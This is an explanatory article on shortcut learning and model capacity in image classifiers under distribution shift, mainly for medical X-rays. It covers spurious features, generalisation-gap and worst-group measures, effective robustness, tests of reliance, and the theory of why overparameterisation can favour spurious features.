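# Model capacity and shortcut learning under distribution shift

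## Shortcuts, model capacity and distribution shift

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. Training adjusts the classifier's numerical settings, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Shortcut learning occurs when the resulting rule depends on something that predicts the label in those examples but not elsewhere. Model capacity is the range of functions a classifier can fit, and it is not obvious whether higher capacity makes shortcut learning worse or better.

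In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when location no longer distinguished stars from moons, because it had learned where the shapes were. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller than the stars, and nothing in the training pictures showed that the researchers meant the network to use shape.

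Shape is the core feature here because its relationship to the label holds in new settings. Location is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. Medical papers often call the spurious feature a "confound". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such features to two sources. Some correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds appear more often in front of water. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The survey also notes that the core feature depends on the task, so water would be the core feature for a habitat classifier.

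Shortcuts cause harm under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin et al., 2022) lists causes of this shift in medicine, including different scanners, lighting, viewing angles and patient populations. Researchers therefore distinguish between internal test data, which are held back from the training source, and external test data, which come from a source not used in training.

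### A hospital marker in 1,000 X-rays

Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a lung disease. Most of the sick patients are on one ward, where technicians place a small metal marker on the film. The presence or absence of the marker matches the diagnosis in 950 cases.

| | Marker on film | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 475 (majority) | 25 (minority) |
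| No disease | 25 (minority) | 475 (majority) |

The 950 films in which marker and diagnosis agree form the majority groups, and the other 50 form the minority groups. A rule that uses only the marker is right exactly when the two agree, so its accuracy is 95% on further films from the same hospital, 50% at a hospital where marker and disease are unrelated, and 0% on the minority cases. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) stress this point about their own experiments. When all the test cases contradict the shortcut, accuracy near zero indicates that the model relies on it, since a model that had learned nothing would score at chance.

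A competing rule could use the signs of disease in the lung and be right 90% of the time in every group, at any hospital. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples. Loss is a number that grows as the output departs from the label. If loss counts errors, the marker rule has a total loss of 50 and the lung rule 100, so ERM favours the marker rule.

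*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of reweighting that divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that all four groups carry equal weight. The marker rule is then always right in two groups and always wrong in the other two. Its weighted accuracy is 50%, against 90% for the lung rule, so training now favors the lung rule. This method requires knowing, at training time, which group each film belongs to.

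The example is simplified, but real data can come close to it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of films and the other in 1.2%. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) A network trained on the pooled films reached 0.931 on internal test data and 0.815 at a third hospital system. The hospital was available as a cue, since a network trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of films from the two sites. However, the drop in AUC does not by itself prove that the pneumonia network used that cue.

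### What "capacity" can mean

The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a model's expressive capacity, which is what it could express, from its effective complexity, which is what it does express after training. For example, the formula *ax*² + *bx* + *c* can represent any parabola. If training settles on *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, the model has the effective complexity of a straight line, although its expressive capacity is still quadratic.

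Experiments mostly vary cruder measures of capacity, such as parameter count (the number of adjustable values), width (the number of units in a layer) and depth (the number of layers). Hu and colleagues note that adding depth at the same width cannot shrink the range of functions a network can represent, because the extra layers could pass their input through unchanged. Some studies keep the network the same and change how many of its layers are trainable. Others vary regularisation, typically a penalty on large parameter values, which restricts how much of its capacity the model can use in practice without changing its size.

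These quantities do not rise and fall together, and the everyday labels for models obscure some of the differences. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Even this simple calculation needs 50,176 weights for a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, about fifty for every film in the example above.

A neural network has hidden layers between its input and output. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum, applies a nonlinear function, commonly one that sets negative values to zero, and passes the result on. A shallow network has one or a few hidden layers, and a deep network has many. Researchers can also fit a linear classifier on frozen deep features. To do this, they first train a deep network, often on a different and larger collection of images, then freeze everything except the last layer and fit a linear model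 to the values the network computes. This leaves few trainable parameters, but the path from pixels to label is still as deep as before.

A network can rely on a shortcut even when it has also learned the intended features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. In its training set, 4,555 images show a bird against its usual background and 240 do not. A 50-layer network trained on images with this degree of correlation scored 73.8% on its worst group. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey at test time, the same network scored 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Retraining only that layer on a small set with balanced groups removed much of the problem.

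Last-layer retraining looks weaker in medicine. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Shortcuts encoded in a pretrained network can also spread to several tasks built on it, according to *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical image features. A simple classifier on top of deep features is therefore a poor test of whether simple models avoid shortcuts.

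### When many rules fit equally well

A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. The comparison of 50 errors with 100 no longer applies to such a model. It can use the marker and memorise the 50 exceptions, or use the lung and memorise the 100 films it would otherwise misclassify. Either way it makes no training errors in any group, so even reweighting does little to favour one solution over the other.

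When several solutions fit the data equally well, the outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to pick some solutions over others. Sagawa and colleagues argue that this bias can make a model with extra parameters rely more on the spurious feature, at least under reweighting. Geirhos and colleagues use the term more broadly, for everything that influences which solutions are learnable and how readily: the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. Their stars and moons example shows the effect of architecture. The network that learned location was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the image.

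*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that parameter count is a poor proxy for complexity, and cites evidence that larger networks often have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. For example, a polynomial of very high order will still fit a straight line to points that lie on one, if it has a penalty that grows with the order of each term. A bias towards simplicity helps a model avoid fitting noise, but whether it helps the model avoid shortcuts depends on which feature is simpler. A metal marker in an X-ray is much simpler than a lung, so the bias may favour the shortcut.

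*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses how regularisation affects linear regression on inputs with a core part and a spurious part. To measure reliance on the spurious part separately from test error, the paper replaces the core part of an input with an unrelated one and computes how far the output still tracks the original label. With enough data and no regularisation, this reliance averages zero, but regularisation introduces it. The amount of regularisation that gives the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where adding more increases the reliance. In this setting, restricting the model made it rely more on the spurious feature, and some of that reliance improved its performance on data like the training data.

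### Two opposed expectations

Many people who work with medical data expect flexible models to be more prone to learning shortcuts. Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2019) argue in *It's easy to fool yourself* that models built on hand-designed measurements have fewer parameters with which to learn spurious signal, while deep networks trained on raw images can exploit the camera type, lighting or background noise. Petersen and colleagues likewise attribute both shortcuts and fragility under distribution shift to deep networks' vast number of parameters and failure to use prior knowledge.

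The confounds can be very faint. Dartmouth Health reports that the algorithm in its researchers' knee X-ray work could even learn to predict the year a film was taken, and that attempts to remove such cues had only marginal success because the models found other hidden patterns. A small model would probably miss many of these. There is also some evidence from controlled data. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found that linear models were relatively unbiased between features, but that a single hidden layer was enough to introduce a bias.

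But many shortcuts are easy to detect. Venugopalan and colleagues also trained models to distinguish neurons with a mutation linked to the disease ALS from neurons without it. Their deep network did best, but a logistic regression (a linear classifier) given only the number of cells in each image did about as well. A model doesn't need much capacity to exploit a shortcut as simple as cell count.

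The opposite expectation comes from the difficulty of representing the core feature. If the true rule is too complicated for a model class to represent, no amount of data will help. The standard small example is exclusive-or (XOR). Suppose a disease is present when exactly one of two signs appears on the film, and each sign is coded as +1 if present and −1 if absent. A linear model gives each film the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. The scores of the two kinds of diseased film add up to 2*b*, and so do the scores of the two kinds of healthy film. To classify all four correctly, the model would need one sum to be positive and the other negative, which is impossible because they are equal. If the films also carry a marker, the marker is the only useful feature for a linear model. A network with four hidden units can represent the true rule exactly.

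A network that can represent a rule may still fail to learn it. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained with SGD on XOR plus a linear spurious feature, learns the spurious feature first. If the minority share shrinks towards zero as the inputs grow, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data to learn XOR alone. They also have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR if the minority share stays constant.

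Chou and Hoang observed both outcomes in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, depending on the training data. The task was to say whether five integers have an odd sum, and the shortcut was whether the largest of them is odd. When the shortcut was right in 90% of training examples, a two-layer model reached perfect accuracy on cases that contradict the shortcut in 23 of 30 runs, while no one-layer model did so in more than 1. When the shortcut was right only half the time, the same two-layer model never succeeded, and the smallest one-layer model succeeded in 10 runs.

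### Reliance and lost performance are separate matters

Capacity can affect a model's reliance on spurious features differently from its generalisation gap, which is internal minus external performance. A model that depends entirely on the marker may lose nothing at a new hospital that uses markers in the same way, and one that ignores the marker may still do worse there because the scanner is noisier or the patients are older. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the same network, relying on the same learned features, had an AUC of 0.750 on internal data, 0.695 at a second hospital system and 0.725 at a third. The fall was statistically significant only at the second, though the third had just 39 pneumonia cases, too few to measure a moderate loss.

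A model with a wider gap between its accuracy at home and elsewhere can still be the better choice. Suppose a small classifier gets 80% right at its home hospital and 78% at a new one, while a large classifier gets 95% and 85%. The large one loses five times as many percentage points, and some of that loss may well come from relying on the marker, but it still makes fewer mistakes at the new hospital.

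## How the loss of performance on new data is measured

Whether large or small models cope better with new data depends partly on how one measures the loss. The usual measure is the generalisation gap:

gap = internal performance − external performance

The performance measure can be AUC, accuracy or another score. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) subtracts in the opposite order, so a drop in performance is a negative number there.

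Suppose two models have these results:

| | Internal AUC | External AUC | Gap | Share of above-chance AUC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 49% |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 33% |

Model A has the larger gap and also loses a larger share of its above-chance performance. A started 0.49 above the 0.5 expected from guessing and lost 0.24, about half, while B started 0.30 above it and lost 0.10, a third. But A is still the better model on the new data, so a hospital choosing between the two should go by the external column. The gap is more useful as a warning about how far to trust a score measured somewhere else.

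A model can have a small gap between its accuracy on the original data and on new data without being accurate on either. A model that guesses at random has no gap, and *Leaving Reality to Imagination* notes that a classifier may become less accurate as it closes the gap.

The measured loss also depends on the choice of metric. AUC reflects only the order in which a model ranks patients. If every risk score at a new hospital comes out too high, the AUC stays the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold goes off too often. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of prediction models for intensive care, gives an example from a 2019 competition to predict sepsis. The AUC generally fell only mildly in new data. But on a metric that credits warnings from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after it, the predictions at the new hospital scored worse than making no predictions.

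### Smaller gaps and fewer shortcuts

It is tempting to conclude from the table that model A relies more on shortcuts than model B. That does not follow. Take the marker rule and the lung rule from the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, and suppose that a second hospital uses markers in nearly the same way but has an older scanner, which makes signs of disease harder to see:

| Rule | First hospital | Second hospital | Gap |
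|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Lung only | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Marker on half the films, lung on the rest | 92.5% | 82.5% | 10 points |

Here the rule that is nothing but a shortcut has the smallest gap. More generally, if a model uses the marker on a random share *r* of the films and the lung on the rest, then

gap = *r* × (fall in the marker rule's accuracy) + (1 − *r*) × (fall in the lung rule's accuracy)

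More reliance on the marker widens the gap only if the marker rule loses more accuracy than the lung rule. At a hospital with the same scanner, where marker and disease are unrelated, the marker rule's accuracy falls by 45 points and the lung rule's doesn't fall. The gap then indicates *r* fairly well, but researchers rarely know that they are in this situation.

A model that uses only core features might do worse elsewhere for many reasons. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts the differences between medical datasets into five types. The patients may differ in age, sex or genetics (population shift). The disease may be more common in one place (prevalence shift) or take a different form in the body (manifestation shift). Annotators may follow different definitions (annotation shift), and the scanner or imaging protocol may differ (acquisition shift).

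A difference in prevalence alone can change a classifier's accuracy. A classifier that detects 95% of diseased patients and clears 80% of healthy ones is right 87.5% of the time if half the patients have the disease, but 81.5% of the time if 10% do. Its AUC would not change, as long as diseased patients look the same in both populations and so do healthy ones. Prevalence also affects calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*.

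The share of malignant cases can differ enormously between real sites. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 test cases at the original site were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at a second site and 447 of 449 at a third. An AUC at the third site would rest on comparisons with just two benign cases. The study attributes the drops in performance to differences in the data, because the drops were similar for all its models. This is plausible, but similar drops would also occur if all the models had learned the same shortcut.

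*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated several distribution shifts one at a time and found that performance dropped considerably on lower-quality images and on images from patients with other illnesses.

A change in the mix of mild and severe cases is harder to spot, because it changes the AUC even when the model is exactly right. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated patients with a single risk factor. It had a standard deviation of 1, and each unit added 3 to the log odds of the outcome. A logistic regression developed on these patients had a median AUC of 0.92. In a new population, the risk factor had the same effect but varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The AUC fell to 0.88 only because there were fewer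 easy cases.

Nieboer and colleagues also simulated the reverse. In another population, the risk factor added only 2 to the log odds, but its standard deviation was 1.5. The model now overestimated the effect of the risk factor, but its AUC was still 0.92 because the weaker effect and the wider spread cancel out (2 × 1.5 = 3 × 1).

One can partly separate the two causes by estimating the AUC the model would have in the new population if its predicted risks were correct. To do this, one simulates outcomes for the new patients using their predicted risks, then computes the model's AUC on the simulated outcomes. In the population with the weaker effect, this benchmark AUC was 0.96, so the model's actual AUC of 0.92, though unchanged, was lower than it would have been with correct predictions.

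Nieboer and colleagues applied the same benchmark to a model that predicts death after brain injury, which had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it. In one later dataset it scored 0.68 against a benchmark of 0.69, so most of the loss came from the different mix of patients. In another it scored 0.69 against a benchmark of 0.77, so the loss was larger than the drop from 0.71 suggests. The method assumes that the predicted risks are correct, so the benchmark would be too high for an overconfident neural network.

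A model can have a small gap and still rely on shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks that lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. They also trained separate networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these worked well on both internal and external X-rays. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a COVID-19 classifier could use sex as a cue without losing performance at the new ones. Some of the performance that the COVID-19 networks kept may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

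### Worst-group error

The measure that Sagawa and colleagues use avoids the comparison between hospitals. It splits test data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and takes the highest error rate:

worst-group error = max over groups *g* of Pr(wrong label | example in *g*)

In the example of 1,000 X-rays, the marker rule has an average error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%. For the lung rule, both are 10%. All the X-rays come from one hospital, so a change of hospital cannot explain the difference.

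A group can still have high error for reasons other than the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues point out that groups in real datasets may differ in more than the spurious feature. For instance, one group may have more wrong labels. In the X-ray example, the 25 sick patients without a marker were probably on other wards, perhaps because their disease was mild, and mild disease is harder to see on any X-ray. A model that ignored the marker could still have its highest error in that group.

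Minority groups tend to be small, which makes their measured error rates noisy. With 25 test films and a true error rate of 20%, the estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Worst-group error is the maximum of several such estimates, so it is biased upward. If four groups each had 25 films and a true error rate of 20%, the measured worst-group error would average about 28%. Researchers can only compute worst-group error for a cue that somebody has thought of and recorded.

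### External performance compared with a prediction

Models A and B differed in how good they were to begin with as well as in how much they lost. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate these by comparing each model with others of the same internal accuracy. They took 78 standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below the prediction:

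effective robustness = external accuracy − β(internal accuracy)

Here β is the fitted prediction. It is a straight line after both accuracies are converted to log odds, so that

logit β(*x*) = *w* · logit(*x*) + *b*, where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

and *w* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the fit.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the need to compare a model's accuracy on new data with the accuracy predicted from its original score. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. Suppose, to extend the example, that the fitted line multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.6. For the first model, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2.4 to 1, which gives a predicted accuracy of 70.6%. For the second, they fall from 9 to 1 to 5.4 to 1, which gives 84.4%. The first model is therefore 4.4 points above its prediction and the second is 8.4 points below, although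 the second is slightly more accurate on the new data.

The same line shows a problem with using the plain gap to compare models of different sizes. A typical model at 80% accuracy has a gap of 9.4 points, and a typical model at 90% has a gap of 5.6 points. If larger models are more accurate, their gaps can shrink without any change in effective robustness.

A model's effective robustness can also improve while its external accuracy falls. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in external accuracy when a model is modified. In a test on video frames, networks trained to withstand deliberate small changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They were more accurate on the frames than their low internal accuracy predicted, but less accurate than ordinary networks.

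A more basic limitation is that the baseline comes from other models. If they all rely on the same shortcut, the fitted line already includes the loss of performance it causes, so a model exactly on the line may rely on the shortcut as much as the others do.

The method also needs models that differ in internal accuracy. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) applied it to blood-cell classifiers whose internal accuracies were all between 0.98 and 0.997. Because this range was so narrow, the fitted line was not very informative, and ranking the models by their distance from it gave mostly the same order as ranking them by their performance on the external data.

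The choice of internal test set can even reverse which models seem more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models generally seemed more robust when ImageNet was the internal test set, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the test set was made from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on an internal test set that does not match its training data, which lowers its predicted external accuracy and makes its actual external accuracy look better than expected.

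Their solution is to predict external accuracy from both internal accuracies, *x* and *y*, at once:

logit β(*x*, *y*) = *w*ₓ · logit(*x*) + *w*ᵧ · logit(*y*) + *b*

In a second comparison, between models trained on ImageNet and models trained on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, this reduced the ImageNet models' average effective robustness on one external test set from 3.9 points to 0.6. The problem is likely to affect comparisons of model size whenever the larger models were also trained on different data.

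### Direct tests of reliance

All the measures so far count errors. A direct test of whether a model relies on a cue changes or masks that cue, leaves the rest of the input alone and records the effect on the output. The result may be the average change in the model's score or the share of inputs for which the predicted label flips.

DeGrave and colleagues took the small letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray and swapped them between a film from a patient with COVID-19 and a film from a patient without it. The log odds of COVID-19 that the network assigned to the negative film rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Pasting any foreign patch into an image might disturb a network, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. If *r* of *n* random swaps have a greater effect than the letter swap, the *p*-value is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Here it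 was 0.005, so only four of the 1,000 random swaps had a greater effect.

Masking has a similar difficulty. An X-ray with a black square on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may change because of the square rather than because the cue is missing.

Some cues, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, affect the appearance of the whole chest. Immobile patients more often have their X-rays taken lying down, with the beam going from front to back. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw each X-ray as if the beam had come from the other direction. They tested ten classifiers for effusion (fluid around the lungs), trained on data with increasingly strong correlations between effusion and beam direction. Redrawing the X-rays changed 11% of predictions for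 the classifier trained without the correlation, and 47% for the one trained with the strongest. The AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so the problem would have been hard to detect from AUC alone.

Such a test needs a baseline like the 11% because the generator may alter more than the beam direction. When Xing and colleagues checked the redrawn films with a separate classifier, it found the original effusion status in only about 73% of them. Some of the missing 27% may be the classifier's own mistakes. Either way, the rise from 11% to 47% is better evidence of reliance than the 47% alone.

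Another test takes less work because it doesn't require editing the inputs. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, looks at examples where the cue is present but the label contradicts it. If the model predicts the cue's usual label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, it may be relying on the cue. For the X-rays, the test would measure how often the model classifies healthy patients with a marker as diseased. Those patients may differ from others in more than the marker, though, and *UNMASK* uses the comparison only as a screen before it generates edited texts.

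Another option is to keep the test data fixed and change the training data. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares a model trained on skewed data with one trained on clean data, and treats the increase in error as a measure of shortcut learning. Both models are tested on the same data, so blurred images or odd labels affect them both. However, this method needs clean training data, which are hard to obtain in medicine.

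Showing that a model's internal features contain a cue is not enough to show that the model uses it as a shortcut. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, gave chest X-ray models a second output that predicted the patient's age. They strengthened or reversed this output's influence on training to vary how much information about age the features shared by both outputs held. They trained five models at each of 25 settings and measured how much the models' error rates depended on age.

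Some models trained on different data encoded age about equally well, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Among these models, performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of age if the training data linked age to disease, and by 1.6% if the data were balanced. Brown and colleagues therefore look for a shortcut by checking whether the performance gap between ages grows as a model encodes more about age. A model for skin conditions encoded age strongly and had large performance gaps in recognising acne, but they found no significant link between the two.

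### Pairing the spurious part with an unrelated core part

The covariance that Bombari and Mondelli use is a mathematical version of the direct test. Write an input as a core part *x* and a spurious part *s*, with label *g*. Replace *x* with *x̃*, the core part of an unrelated input, and compute

*C* = Cov( *f*(*x̃*, *s*), *g* )

where *f* is the model's output. The new core part contains no information about the original label. If the output still tends to follow that label, it must do so through *s*. A model that ignores *s* has *C* = 0.

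For example, code disease as +1 and health as −1, and code the marker the same way. Suppose the signs in the lung match the diagnosis exactly and the model's output is 0.7*x* + 0.3*s*. After the swap, the first term is unrelated to the original diagnosis. The marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of films and disagrees in 5%, so with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients its covariance with the diagnosis is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Therefore, *C* = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

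*C* depends on the data and on the scale of the model's output, which matters when comparing models. At a hospital where marker and disease are unrelated, the same model would have *C* = 0, although its output would still change with the marker. Shrinking both weights to a tenth of their size reduces *C* to 0.027, but the model still relies on the marker in the same proportion. Bombari and Mondelli note that very strong regularisation drives *C* to zero in this way, while making predictions worse.

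When outputs and labels both have mean 0 and an average square of 1, *C* limits how well a model can do on new data. The mean squared error on inputs with independently drawn core and spurious parts is at least 2 − 2√(1 − *C*²). For *C* = 0.6, this bound is 0.4, compared with an error of 1 for always answering 0.

### What a fair test of capacity needs

To isolate the effect of capacity, a study should train every model on the same data, including any pretraining data. Otherwise a test set may be external for one model and familiar to another. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises this concern about pretrained weights. The 2026 blood-cell paper demonstrates it by training a general-purpose image network on some labelled data from one of the external scanners. The network's score rose from 0.497 to 0.778 on that scanner and from 0.614 to 0.761 on one it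 had not seen, but hardly changed on the internal source (0.987 before, 0.982 after).

Each size also needs its own tuning, because the learning rate and regularisation that suit a large network may not suit a small one. DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, trained a network with a simpler architecture, which they treated as lower in capacity, using the same settings as their main network. They also started it from random weights, whereas the main network was pretrained. Differences between the two are hard to attribute to capacity alone. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete without a stated rule for choosing among trained models. A comparison of network sizes should also include such a rule.

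Keeping the model with the best internal score is the natural choice, but it can discard the models that perform best on external data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that external accuracy sometimes fell during training as internal accuracy rose. Choosing by external score would avoid this problem, but the external data could then no longer serve as an independent test. A reasonable compromise is to fix the selection rule in advance, apply it to every model size and report how external performance changed over training.

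Repeated runs are necessary because chance alone can produce large differences. Teney and colleagues compared ten copies of one network that differed only in their random seed for pretraining. The copies had similar internal accuracy but clearly different external accuracy. With only one run per model size, such a difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of capacity.

Testing on several external datasets is necessary because some of them may contain the same shortcut as the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this with images of digits whose colour predicts the label. Standard methods stayed accurate on two sets where colour and label were correlated in the same direction, but did badly on a third where the correlation was reversed. Testing on only the first two sets would not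 have revealed the problem, and averaging accuracy over all three would have understated it.

Finally, the study should report both the gap and how much each model relies on the cue, measured with the same edited inputs for every model size. If only the gap grows with size, the larger models are probably losing performance because of an untested cue or for some other reason. If only reliance grows, the external hospitals may share the cue, and the larger models could still fail at a hospital without it.

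## Theory: when extra parameters favour the spurious feature

When researchers compare a small network with a large one, several things usually differ at once. In a mathematical model, they can add parameters and hold everything else fixed, but the data have to be much simpler. Theorists who have done this disagree about whether extra parameters help, mostly because they make different assumptions about the data. Sagawa and colleagues argued in detail that extra parameters can hurt.

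### Room to memorise

Their model reduces each example to a list of numbers. As before, the label *g* is +1 for disease and −1 for health, and the marker *a* is coded the same way. The classifier receives three kinds of input:

- a core feature *x*, which is *g* plus random noise
- a spurious feature *s*, which is *a* plus random noise, usually much less of it
- *N* noise features, which are unrelated to both *g* and *a*

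In the majority groups *a* = *g*, and in the minority groups *a* = −*g*. The classifier is a logistic regression with one weight per input, so it has *N* + 2 parameters. Sagawa and colleagues increase its capacity by adding noise features.

These features carry no information about disease, but they allow the classifier to memorise individual films. Each film has its own random pattern of noise values, and when *N* is much larger than the number of films, any two patterns are nearly at right angles. Adding a multiple of one film's pattern to the weights therefore changes the output for that film but barely affects the output for any other, in training or testing. In real X-rays, incidental details unique to each film could play the same role.

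### Why reweighting stops working

Reweighting favours the core feature only while the classifier still makes training errors. Once the classifier can fit every film, the weights in the loss no longer affect which solution training reaches.

To see why, define an example's margin as its score multiplied by its label, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss for a large margin *m* is approximately *e*^(−*m*). Multiplying it by a factor *k* gives

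*k* · *e*^(−*m*) = *e*^(−(*m* − ln *k*))

which is the same as subtracting ln *k* from the margin. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, each minority film counts 19 times as much as a majority film, and ln 19 is about 2.9. If the classifier already gets every film right, training can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all its parameters, so the margins grow without limit. A difference of 2.9 matters when margins are around 5 but is negligible when they are around 5,000.

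At that stage, the films with the smallest margins account for nearly all the loss. The classifier therefore approaches the maximum-margin solution, whether or not training is reweighted. This solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given overall size of the parameters. Equivalently, it has the smallest sum of squared parameters among all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

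Memorising a film means using the noise features to raise its margin, and raising it by Δ adds an amount proportional to Δ² to this sum. The patterns are nearly at right angles to each other, so these amounts add up across films. The solution therefore tends to use whichever feature leaves less to memorise.

### Counting the examples to memorise

A simple count shows which feature that is. It is much cruder than the proof because it treats the spurious feature as noise-free, counts every memorised example equally and considers only rules that use one of the two features.

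Suppose there are 3,000 training examples and the core feature has noise variance 1. For a diseased patient, *x* has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it falls below zero with probability 15.9%. A rule that uses only the core feature therefore gets about 476 examples wrong and must memorise them, while a rule that uses only the spurious feature must memorise the whole minority.

| Minority share | Core noise variance | Spurious-only rule memorises | Core-only rule memorises | Less to memorise |
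|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 300 | 476 | Spurious |
| 20% | 1 | 600 | 476 | Core |
| 10% | 0.25 | 300 | 68 | Core |

With memorisation, both rules fit the training data perfectly, but the spurious-only rule fails on new minority examples. The preference shifts from the spurious feature to the core feature when the minority share exceeds 15.9% or the core feature becomes clear enough.

The count ignores that some examples need larger corrections than others. Suppose each correction Δ has a penalty of Δ², and each rule uses the weight that minimises its total penalty. With a minority share of *q*, the spurious-only rule then has a penalty of 4*q*(1 − *q*) per example, which is 0.36 at 10% and 0.64 at 20%. The core-only rule's penalty is about 0.46. The preference still flips to the core-only rule as the minority grows, but at a share of about 13%. A real solution can also mix the two features,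 so its reliance on the marker would probably fall gradually.

### The theorem

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this argument that covers every classifier in the model, including those that mix the features. Their Theorem 1 assumes that:

- the majority groups make up at least 1 − 1/2001 of the training data, and there are at least 100 minority examples
- the noise variance of the core feature is at least 1
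- the noise variance of the spurious feature is at most 1/(16 ln(100 *M*)), where *M* is the number of majority examples
- the total variance of the noise features is at most *M*/600²

Under these conditions, once *N* is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than random guessing. With no noise features, the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4. The second result holds as the amount of data goes to infinity, when the majority share is exactly 1 − 1/2001, the core noise variance is 1 and the spurious feature has no noise.

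The proof compares the sums of squared parameters of two kinds of classifier. For a classifier that uses only the spurious feature, the sum can be as low as a constant plus a term proportional to the number of minority examples. For any classifier that uses only the core feature, the sum is at least proportional to the total number of examples.

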